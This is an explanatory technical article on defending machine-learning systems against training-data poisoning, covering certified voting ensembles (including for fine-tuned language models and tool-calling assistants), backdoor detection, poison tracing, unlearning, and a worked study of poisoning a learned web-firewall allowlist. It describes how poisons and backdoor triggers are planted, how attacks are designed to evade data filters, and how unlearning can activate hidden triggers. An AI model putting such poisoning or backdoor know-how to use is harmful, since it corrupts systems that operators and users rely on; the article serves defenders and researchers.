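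Voting can require thousands of models, all of which have to run for every decision, and thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). Wang and Feizi reduced the computation by using narrower networks. A network's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, so 16 networks of a quarter the width should take about as much computation as one full-width network. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, training all 16 took 2.9 hours, while training one full-width network took 5.3. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds with the 16 networks and 14 seconds with the full-width one, partly because some layers don't shrink as quickly as the rest.

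### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and changing an early token can change everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts voting to this problem by certifying the tokens in turn or having the models vote on whole phrases. It also distinguishes preventing any change in the answer from preventing a particular harmful answer.

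Suppose 500 models vote, with 280 for answer A, 220 for B and none for a harmful answer C. Switching 31 votes from A to B changes the result. Making C win takes 168 switched votes, because C has to overtake both A and B. For a model that answers only "allow" or "refuse", guaranteeing that a refusal won't change is the same as guaranteeing that it won't become the harmful answer.

In their largest test, an assistant chose which software tool to call. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and trained a small add-on to a one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 insertions or deletions, or 125 edits to existing examples, to get a different valid tool call. Training and deployment took under two hours on one graphics card. But without enough hardware to run all the models at once, each answer took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3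 seconds for a single model. Adapting only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but reduced the median to 163 insertions or deletions and accuracy from 67% to 54%.

The guarantees were weaker for preference training, where they used 20 parts. After nine changes to the data, they could certify the first token for only 10–46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off vote helped here because there were many possible answers, raising the range to 42–62%.

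Voting also helped against far more poisoned examples than the certificates covered. When Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of the preference data to make answers include a chosen name, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on a single model and at most 6% of the time on the group of 20 models. An operator whose certificate covers only a few poisoned examples may still be usefully protected, though a different attack could succeed more often.

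These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the models start from the same pretrained network, so a trigger already planted there could affect every vote.

### Certifying an ordinary training run

An operator who doesn't want to train many models can train one and try to work out every way poisoning could change it. Sosnin and colleagues' 2025 method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a range for each parameter that contains every value that poisoning within the assumed limit could produce, and widens the ranges as needed at each training step. If every combination of values in the final ranges leads to the same decision, the method certifies that decision.

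The toy scanner's refusal score was s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2, which gave the prohibited bag at (1, 0.6) a score of 0.6. Suppose poisoning could move each of the three numbers in the formula by at most 0.2. The lowest possible score would be 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 − 2.2 = 0.08, so the scanner would be certain to refuse the bag. If the numbers could move by 0.25, the lowest score would be −0.05, and the method could not certify the refusal. The refusal might still be secure, because there may be no set of poisons that pushes all three numbers to their worst values at once. Such a method is *sound*, meaning that its certificates are always right, but not *complete*, because it fails to certify some secure decisions.

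*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) presents a way to find the worst possible attack and prove that nothing worse exists. Mixed-integer programming finds the best solution to a problem in which some quantities are whole numbers, such as a 1 or 0 for whether the attacker alters a given example. The method expresses the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final decisions as one such problem. A solver then searches for strong attacks while lowering a limit on how much damage any attack could do. The proof is complete when the strongest attack found does as much damage as the limit allows.

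So far this works only for tiny models. Every experiment used a single linear layer, and the largest training set had 320 examples. In one test on 100 points with nine features, the solver could prove the exact worst case within an hour only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With six or more, it still gave a valid but inexact limit. Earlier methods could not certify anything in these experiments.

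The proof also covers only one training run, with fixed starting values and a fixed order of examples. The method is far from being able to handle a deep scanner trained on 100,000 images. For now, it is more useful for checking how loose the faster certificates are and for finding out what the worst attacks look like.

### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that a decision won't change, whether or not the decision is right. If 150 of 250 models would allow a prohibited bag after clean training, the scanner lets it through without any attack, and the certificate shows only that a few poisoned examples couldn't make the scanner block it. In the tool-calling test, a third of the calls went to the wrong tool, even though the median guarantee was close to the maximum possible. An auditor should therefore ask for certified accuracy, which counts only decisions that are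 both correct and certified, with a separate figure for prohibited inputs.

The guarantee also holds only up to the stated number of insertions. If it covers 35, then 36 might change the decision. An average or median can also mislead, because an attacker can choose a bag that the models only narrowly refuse.

If the models share anything, one poisoned example can change more than one vote. Levine and Feizi found a minor case of this in existing code, which rescaled every image using averages from the whole training set, so one poisoned example could slightly affect every model. They instead calculated the averages separately for each part of the training set.

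Partition voting protects against a trigger, such as a sticker on a bag, only if models trained on clean data would have refused the bag with the sticker on it by a wide enough margin. If the sticker alone would have made them allow the bag, the attack is evasion and the certificate doesn't help.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives guarantees against changes to both the training data and the input. The method combines private training or partition voting with random noise added to each input. Certifying private training this way requires training many models to estimate how often each decision occurs, and the added noise can lower accuracy.

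The guarantee also covers only small changes to the input. One set of tests on handwritten digits allowed a total change of 0.2, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that equals changing one pixel by a fifth of the range. A sticker that turned 16 pixels from black to white would be a change of 4, which is twenty times the limit.

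## Testing the trained model and responding to suspected poisoning

An operator whose certificates don't cover the attacker's whole poison budget has to attack its own pipeline and see what gets through. This takes a complete copy of the pipeline, including the filters and the augmentation. The copy has to be isolated, because a test poison that leaked into the real training set would be a real attack. The operator then:

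1. trains several clean models from different random starts and notes how often they already allow each prohibited bag that might serve as a target;
2. makes poisons with several published attacks, within the threat model's budget and perturbation bound;
3. trains on the poisoned data with the defence switched off, to confirm that the attacks work;
4. switches the defence on, adapts the poisons to it and retrains from several random starts;
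5. repeats this with new targets.

Step 3 is easy to skip, but an attack that works 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, even if the defence does nothing.

| What to report | How to count it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Share of trials in which the scanner allows the target, with and without the defence | The poisons still work |
| False acceptance | Share of ordinary prohibited bags allowed | The defence removed examples that teach the scanner to refuse |
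| False refusal | Share of ordinary permitted bags refused | The defence made the scanner too strict |
| Data discarded | Poisons, clean permitted bags and clean prohibited bags, counted separately | The filter misses poisons or removes rare kinds of bag |

The last row also helps explain the first. If attack success falls but the filter found few of the poisoned examples, as happened with EPIC, something other than the filter may have stopped the attack.

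### How many trials are enough

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no successes in 100 trials, the true rate could still be about 3%. A single success raises that limit to 4.7%.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on how often the attacker can try. The luggage operator retrains twice a year, which gives a patient attacker 20 attempts in ten years. At 3% each, the chance that at least one works is 46%.

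The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the operator attacks ten bags and retrains ten times for each. Xu and colleagues found that retraining runs for the same target tend to agree, so 100 failures may provide little more evidence than ten. The limit would then be closer to 26% than to 3%. It is better to use a new target and new poisons for each trial, and to retrain several times for the targets that look most vulnerable. The operator should also report results for each target, because the attacker chooses the target, and an attack with a 5% average success rate might work every time on one bag in 20.

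### An attacker who knows the defence

A filter can pass all these tests if the attacks were not designed to evade it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied five filters that discard unusual training examples. One discards examples far from the centre of their class, and another discards those far from their five nearest neighbours. The filters stopped all the existing attacks tested in the paper, so an operator who tried only those attacks would have thought the data well protected.

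Researchers designed attacks to get past filters that screen training data. Adding 3% poisoned examples raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The nearest-neighbour filter detects isolated examples, so the attacker puts the poisons close together. If there are six almost identical poisons, each one's five nearest neighbours are the other five, however far the group is from everything else. Grouping the poisons doesn't evade the filter that measures distance from the class centre. To get past that filter, the attacker chooses the most damaging examples from those it would accept.

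These were linear classifiers, and the attacker could choose labels, had seen the clean data and was trying to raise overall error, so the figures don't predict how often a clean-label attack would get one bag through. But any fixed filter can fail as these did, because an attacker who knows the rule can design poisoned examples that pass it. Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation, a training penalty that limits the effect of any one example, can make a model easier to poison, so even changes that seem certain to help need testing.

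The simulated attacker should know the filter, its threshold and the augmentation. The operator should withhold only what it could keep secret from a real attacker, such as the random starting values or the verified examples that SAGE uses. A better attack may still exist, so the operator should include what the simulated attacker tried when reporting the results.

### What a finished model can reveal

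A buyer who receives a classifier without its training data can examine only the model. One method, *trigger reconstruction*, searches for the smallest pattern that changes the model's decision on many inputs. For a scanner, that might be a patch that makes it allow most bags containing prohibited items. A large enough pattern can do this to any model, so the buyer looks for a suspiciously small one.

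In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tested Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for finding triggers, on several poisoned classifiers. It recovered patterns that the attacker had stamped on images, but it failed to detect triggers such as a pair of glasses worn in front of a face-recognition system or a set of feature values in a malware detector.

Defenders can also compare the model with others known to be clean or poisoned. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer-protection authority that poses as a customer of a company that trains models. The authority supplies clean data, specifies the training method and checks whether the company has added a hidden behaviour, such as classifying pictures of fruit as horses. It trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of its own. It then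 measures how much the company's model differs from the clean ones on a set of images, and uses all 28 models to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

The researchers tested this by classifying each of the 28 models using the other 27. With the best settings, they classified 26 correctly for ordinary CIFAR-10 models and all 28 for models trained to resist small changes to the input. A trigger-reconstruction method never got more than 19 right, and guessing would get about 14. With only 28 models, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%.

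The method was less accurate when some of the poisoned models came from a provider who knew about it and trained them to imitate a clean model. In that test, the best version classified 86% of 50 models correctly, using 180 reference models. That version compares models on images generated from the suspect model, and it did barely better than guessing in a separate test on face recognition. Berta and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes about 100 times the resources needed to train one model, though the authority can reuse the results as long as the test task stays secret.

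The luggage operator could use this to check a contractor that trains on the operator's data, but only if that data is known to be clean. It doesn't work for a product trained on a vendor's private data, because the authority can't train the comparison models.

A poison aimed at one unaltered bag is even harder to detect, because no pattern gets many bags allowed and so there is no trigger to reconstruct. In the two-feature scanner, both original bags keep the same scores after the attack, and only an input with a large second feature shows the change. An auditor of a real network would have thousands of features to explore without knowing the target. Even finding a prohibited bag that the scanner allows wouldn't prove poisoning, because clean networks make mistakes too.

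### After a prohibited input gets through

The first evidence of such an attack may therefore be the prohibited bag itself. Before trying to fix the scanner, the operator should preserve:

- the exact scan and the scores that the classifier gave it;
- the deployed model, with the code, settings and random seeds that produced it;
- the training set as used, along with anything the filters discarded;
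- the records of who supplied, edited and labelled each example.

The operator should also pause scheduled retraining, which could overwrite this evidence, and send similar bags to human inspectors.

Shan and colleagues developed a way to trace a wrong decision back to the poisons that caused it. Their method:

1. estimates how forgetting each training example would change the parameters of the last layer;
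2. splits the examples into two groups with similar effects;
3. makes a copy of the model forget one group, by training it to give every answer equal probability on that group while still classifying the rest correctly;
4. sets the group aside as innocent if the copy is at least as confident in the wrong decision as the original model was;
5. repeats this with the remaining examples until no group looks innocent.

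The method tests groups of training examples because one poison usually has too little effect to measure. In a Bullseye Polytope attack on CIFAR-10, the original model's loss for the attacker's chosen answer was 0.61. Making the model forget a clean group lowered the loss to 0.39, so the model became more confident in that wrong answer. Making it forget a group of poisons raised the loss to 8.81.

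In the next table, precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisons, and recall is the share of poisons that the method flagged. The last column gives both figures for an ordinary filter applied after the attack, which was spectral signatures for the malware detector and deep k-NN for the rest.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | Time | Ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes | 36% and 74% |
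| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 minutes | 49% and 54% |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 minutes | 54% and 47% |
| Trigger in a malware detector | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes | 2% and 15% |

The tracing method does much better partly because it can use the attacker's input. Attackers who knew about the method could hide their poisons only by making them less effective. When they made the Bullseye Polytope poisons more like clean data, the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 9%, but the tracing method's precision and recall never fell below 94.8%.

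The first round also helps show whether poisoning was the cause. If forgetting either group makes the wrong decision less likely, the method classifies that decision as an ordinary error or the result of an evasion attack. It produced no false positives in tests with four kinds of evasion attack and with ordinary errors. But an attacker might design an input that makes the method trace the error to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues therefore want reliable source records and a human check before anyone acts on the result.

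Another approach uses *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training example contributed to one decision. Used directly, they found less than 69% of the poisons in a simple trigger attack. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) got better results by measuring how the estimates change when the attacker's input is blurred or rotated and given a random label. The influence of the poisons almost always falls, while that of clean examples follows no clear pattern. The method also worked against gradient matching.

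Both methods need the whole training set, which nobody has in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) try to identify the malicious participants instead.

### Removing the poisons and retraining

Removing only some of the poisoned examples may not stop the attack. Li and colleagues cite an experiment from *Corrective Machine Unlearning* in which a simple trigger still worked after researchers removed a random half of the poisoned examples and retrained the model. Removing all of them stopped the trigger from working. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) assumed that the defender knew of only 10% of the poisoned examples. After retraining without those, three kinds of trigger still worked 76–100%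 of the time.

If the traced poisons all come from one source, it is therefore safer to discard everything from that source. The luggage operator would lose all 20,000 of the supplier's images, many of them harmless, but wouldn't have to rely on tracing to find every poison.

The operator then retrains from a *trusted snapshot*, a copy of the data and any starting weights stored before the attacker had access. The operator can use source records to estimate how far back to go, and hashes to confirm that the copy hasn't changed since. Running the prohibited bag through archived models shows when the scanner started allowing it, but earlier models may have refused the bag even though their data already contained a few poisons. The operator should train several new models, check that they all refuse the bag, and then repeat the simulated attacks.

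### Repairing a model without starting again

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computing, so researchers have tried *machine unlearning*, which adjusts a trained model to make it behave as if it had never seen certain examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10 by gradient matching, then tested eight unlearning methods with the full list of poisoned examples. Each method could use about a tenth of the computing that the original training took. None did as well as retraining without the poisoned examples.

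The simplest of the eight methods continues training the model on the clean examples. This worked fairly well against poisons meant to lower overall accuracy, raising accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed against targeted poisons, even though accuracy stayed high.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. Poisons move the parameters further than the same number of clean examples do, so undoing the change takes more training. Poisons also move the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect. In the two-feature scanner, an extreme case, the poisoned weights fit both clean bags perfectly, so the loss on those bags is zero and more training on them changes nothing. The scanner still allows the target, whereas one trained from scratch on the same two bags refuses it.

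Results for triggers are more encouraging. Schoepf and Foster's *Potion* (2024) presents a method for defenders who know only some of the poisons. It reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes training a copy of the model on triggered examples to find how the trigger changes the parameters, then subtracting that change. But *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, reports that success varies widely with the type of attack and the setting, even when the defender has identified the poisons.

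A repair can also hide a trigger without removing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited the last layer of their poisoned networks, which cut attack success to 1.5–7.8% and hardly affected accuracy. After one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images, attack success rose back to 76–100%, while in a clean network given the same step it stayed at 1–2%. The edit had left the trigger intact in the earlier layers. They also proved that no test of a model's outputs alone can show that something has been removed from its inner layers. If an operator keeps retraining the same model, a few poisoned examples that tracing missed could bring the trigger back.

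Unlearning can also be part of the attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes planting two sets of examples that teach the model conflicting responses to a trigger, so the trigger has little effect at first. Once the operator makes the model forget one set, the other is no longer counteracted and the trigger starts to work. An operator who deletes data on request should therefore repeat the security tests after each deletion.

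## A worked example: a web firewall that learns what to allow

A web firewall checks each request to a website before it reaches the site's own software, and either passes it on or blocks it. Most web firewalls look for signatures, which are patterns found in known attacks. The Core Rule Set, a free collection of signatures from the security foundation OWASP, adds points to a request for each signature it matches, usually 5 for an attack pattern. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* recommends blocking a request that reaches 5 points, so an attack that matches no signature gets through.

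An *allowlist*, by contrast, describes what legitimate requests look like and refuses everything else. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* gives the example of a field that should contain only a whole number. A rule that accepts only digits blocks every attack that needs any other character, including attacks nobody has seen before. Writing such rules by hand for a large site takes a lot of work, so some firewalls learn them from traffic. The allowlist is then a permission classifier, and the recorded requests are its training data.

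*WAPP* (2026), a September study from the Egyptian security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egypt branch, measured how poisoning affects a firewall like this and the drawbacks of preventing it. The study used three test websites: DVWA and Juice Shop (both deliberately insecure practice sites) and Airport (a local benchmark with about 50 pages and services).

### How an attack becomes normal traffic

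Suppose a simple firewall allows a character in the username field if any recorded username has contained it. After 1,000 ordinary usernames, it allows letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. Then it records one attack containing an apostrophe, an equals sign and a space. It now allows those three characters too, so it will let through any other attack that uses only allowed characters. Another million clean usernames wouldn't help, because this firewall never stops allowing a character.

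An older method has a similar weakness. Kruegel and Vigna (2003), in *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, scored each field on properties such as its length and mix of characters, and by default set the alarm threshold 10% above the highest score in the training data. If that data includes a malicious request, the threshold will be higher than the request's score, and the same request will pass later.

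In this threat model, the attacker can send requests and wants the firewall to allow more of them. The firewall labels requests automatically, recording one as legitimate if the existing signatures don't block it and the website answers it normally.

This attack is closer to label flipping than to clean-label image poisoning, though the firewall itself assigns the false labels. The attacker adds whole requests instead of slightly altering existing examples, and doesn't have to match any features or gradients. A reviewer who read the poisoned requests would often recognise them as attacks.

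The attacker needs a request that gets past the signatures, but finding one may not be hard. *WAPP* tested 11 variants of known attacks against the Core Rule Set at the recommended threshold, and five got through. Three were cross-site scripting, which makes a page run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser, and two were path traversal, which requests files outside the permitted folder. None of the five SQL injections, which insert database commands, got through.

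When the researchers raised the threshold to 100 points, even the standard attacks they tried got through. OWASP CRS warns against high thresholds except during tuning, but notes that new installations often start with a threshold as high as 10,000 and lower it gradually. A firewall that learned its allowlist during this period could record ordinary attacks as normal. Wordfence's *Learning Mode* describes a WordPress firewall setting that deliberately adds requests resembling attacks to the allowlist so that the firewall won't block harmless plugins. A real attack that arrives while the setting is on could be added too.

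### What a few poisoned records did

The researchers trained the allowlist for DVWA's login field on 990 legitimate records plus some attacks recorded as normal. They then sent 10 attacks and 15 legitimate usernames through the live firewall.

| Poisoned share of the records | Poisoned records, approximately | Attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |
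| 3–10% | 31–110 | 100% |

The figures for 0.2% and 0.5% are averages over three runs. Each additional poisoned record, up to ten, let through roughly one more of the ten attacks.

The firewall refused none of the 15 legitimate usernames. Poisoning a list that only grows can't make it refuse something it used to allow, so users would see no new refusals to complain about. Some other detectors can start refusing legitimate traffic when they are poisoned. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied one that compares new traffic with a running average of past traffic. Dragging that average towards an attack can also drag it away from legitimate traffic, and they proved that a limit on false refusals restricts how much the attacker can gain. Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic also restricts the gain, and for an allowlist, only this second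 limit is likely to help.

Even without poison, Airport's free-text comment field admitted three of the ten attacks, because legitimate comments contain the same punctuation as attacks. In a sample of legitimate comments, 27% contained an apostrophe and 7% a slash, so a list that allows every character in its training data will allow attacks built from those characters. With 1% poison, the field admitted all ten.

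The comment rule was also too strict. It refused none of the first 15 legitimate comments but 13 of another 50, presumably because those 13 contained characters that the training comments didn't.

### Seven ways to decide which traffic to trust

*WAPP* tests seven *trust signals*, checks on the recorded traffic that need no separate set of clean examples. The researchers tried all 128 combinations on Airport, using 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned training records that they generated.

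Their resilience score combines two failure rates. If a is the share of test attacks admitted and r is the share of learned rules that admit at least one attack, the score is

1 − 2ar/(a + r)

With no signals, the firewall admitted 23 of 66 attacks and 8 of its 11 rules let something through, for a score of 0.53. With all seven signals, it admitted 6 attacks and scored 0.90. The share of attacks blocked, which is a separate measure from the score, rose from 65% to 91%. Kruegel and Vigna's method scored 0.62 on the same data.

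The last column of the table gives each signal's Shapley value, the improvement from adding that signal, averaged over every order in which the seven signals could be added. These values sum to the total improvement of 0.37.

| Signal | What it does | Score on its own | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flags | Drops requests that match signatures, and suppresses sources that do so repeatedly | 0.73 | 0.097 |
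| Response status | Drops requests that the website didn't answer successfully | 0.73 | 0.097 |
| Number of sources | Requires requests from at least 50 addresses before writing a rule | 0.57 | 0.009 |
| Number of requests | Requires at least 50 requests before writing a rule | 0.57 | 0.009 |
| Spread over time | Ignores behaviour that lasts less than 12 hours | 0.57 | 0.009 |
| Cap per source | Limits how many requests from one address count | 0.53 | 0 |
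| Frequency floor | Allows a special character only if at least 90% of the field's recorded values contain it | 0.74 | 0.149 |

Using attack flags and response status together still gives 0.73, so the two are redundant here. Combining either one with the frequency floor gives 0.91, slightly more than using all seven signals. That result comes from one mix of attackers, and the researchers preferred the full set because it scored 0.90 against all five mixes they tried. Removing the frequency floor from the full set lowers the score to 0.77, while removing any other single signal doesn't lower it.

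Of the 116 poisoned records, 40 passed the record filter. Most did little harm, because the frequency floor leaves a poisoned record in the data but keeps its unusual characters out of the rule. Suppose a share c of clean values contain a certain character, and the attacker's requests, all containing it, make up a share s of the records. The character then appears in s + (1 − s)c of all values. To reach a floor f, the attacker needs

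s = (f − c)/(1 − c)

If no clean value contains the character, a floor of 0.90 forces the attacker to supply 90% of the traffic. With 990 clean records, that is 8,910 poisoned records.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew about the source and time checks and satisfied both by using 60 addresses over more than 12 hours. But the character the attacker wanted to add never appeared in more than half the values, so the floor excluded it and no attack succeeded.

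Without the floor, a patient attacker would have had a much easier time. F5's *Policy Builder*, a guide from a firewall vendor, advises operators to consider accepting a change when many requests from many addresses support it, and 60 rented addresses could produce that pattern. Checks on timing have a similar weakness. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) used 500 hours of real traffic from three servers. The researchers trained a separate model on each three-hour slice and discarded any traffic that too many of the models flagged as abnormal. One detector caught no attacks when trained on the raw traffic and all of them when trained on the cleaned traffic. When the researchers put the same attack into every slice, it caught only 29–38%.

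### What the full defence refused

The researchers then repeated the poisoning tests with the default version of the defence, which uses every signal except the cap per source. It admitted none of the ten attacks at any poison level up to 10%. But it also refused 12 of the 15 legitimate login values and every legitimate comment, well above the study's 5% limit for false refusals. The poisoning result is therefore weak evidence that the defence is useful, since a firewall that blocked all traffic would also admit no attacks.

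The frequency floor causes most of this. If a third of users have a hyphen in their username, the hyphen falls far short of the 90% floor, and the firewall refuses every username that contains one. The problem didn't show up in the earlier tests on Airport, where the firewall refused only 4 of 180 legitimate requests, because those tests contained no text with much punctuation.

With a lower floor, the firewall refuses fewer legitimate entries in the login field. In another test with 43 legitimate usernames, it refused 28 at a floor of 0.90, 13 at 0.20 and none at 0.10. At 0.10 it still blocked all 13 attacks, though it admitted two of four harmless probes testing the edges of the rule.

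But the study doesn't report any poisoning test at that floor. By the formula above, the attacker would need only 10% of the records to add a new character, which means 110 poisoned records alongside 990 clean ones. The attacker with 60 addresses got a character into as many as half the values, which would have been more than enough.

Comments are harder to handle because the floor can't separate useful punctuation from dangerous punctuation. With the floor at 0.90, the firewall blocked "Great product, arrived on time!" for its comma and exclamation mark. An operator can instead approve characters one at a time. When the researchers approved only the full stop, the firewall allowed "Great product. Thanks" but still blocked a path traversal attack, which also needed a slash. The apostrophe is a harder choice because both ordinary English and many attacks use it.

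### Deciding field by field

An operator shouldn't switch the allowlist on or off for the whole site, because results differ so much between fields. The next table uses rules learned with the default floor of 0.90. The page-number figures come from a separate test, which used the five attacks that had got past the signatures. The other rules were trained on clean data.

| Field | Legitimate values refused | Attacks admitted | Decision |
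|---|---|---|---|
| Page number | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 | Enforce, with a rule written by hand |
| Login by email address | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 | Enforce after a trial in log-only mode |
| Item number | 0 of 50 | 4 of 10 | Fix the gap and retest first |
| Search term | 7 of 50 | 0 of 10 | Log only, until someone has approved more characters |
| Login by username | 38 of 50 | 0 of 10 | Don't enforce at this floor; test a lower one with poison |
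| Comment | 39 of 50 | 0 of 10 | Don't enforce; rely on signatures and secure code |

The developers already know that a page number contains only digits, so they can write that rule without training data, which leaves an attacker nothing to poison. In a wider test on Juice Shop, the firewall admitted 12 of 100 attacks, all on pages whose address contains an item number. Those attacks changed the address so that it no longer matched the page's rule, which is probably why the firewall admitted them. Refusing unknown addresses should close that gap, though it could also block new pages.

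The researchers also gave the same clean records to a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and asked it to write the rules. The result was promising for usernames, where its rule refused none of 50 legitimate values and admitted none of ten attacks. Its rule for comments refused 13 of 50 legitimate values and admitted two of ten attacks. The researchers kept the statistical method as the default, partly because it costs nothing to run, but all 15 language-model runs together cost 27 cents. They suggest using the model to propose characters for a person to approve, which seems sensible for usernames. They didn't test the model on poisoned records.

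The operator can also restrict who supplies the training traffic. *Applying policy learning*, from the firewall vendor Airlock, recommends learning from trusted users, and VMware offers a setting that learns only from people who have logged in. That setting excludes anonymous attackers but not those who can open an account. It also does little for a login form, since people filling it in haven't logged in yet. F5's *Changing How a Security Policy is Built* warns that treating every address as trusted could compromise the policy.

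The study's figures alone don't justify deploying any of the decisions in the table. The study used traffic from test applications and simulated attackers, and the adaptive attackers concentrated on the source and time checks. The live poisoning tests covered only two fields, and the improvement from 0.53 to 0.90 comes from a different dataset than the login results. The samples are also small. Even zero refusals among 43 usernames is compatible with a true refusal rate of almost 7%, above the study's 5% limit. An operator would need at least 59 legitimate values with no refusals to rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

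OWASP advises running a new rule in log-only mode first, so that the operator can see which legitimate requests it would block. The operator should do this with real traffic, and should also repeat the poisoning test on an isolated copy, using the floor they intend to use. The firewall's confidence score can't replace these checks. The username rule scored 0.77, well above the suggested cutoff of 0.59, but refused 28 of 43 legitimate usernames.

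Whenever the firewall relearns a rule, someone should compare the new version with the old one and approve each newly allowed character. This is much easier than auditing a neural network, because a person can read the whole rule and ask why usernames may now contain an apostrophe.
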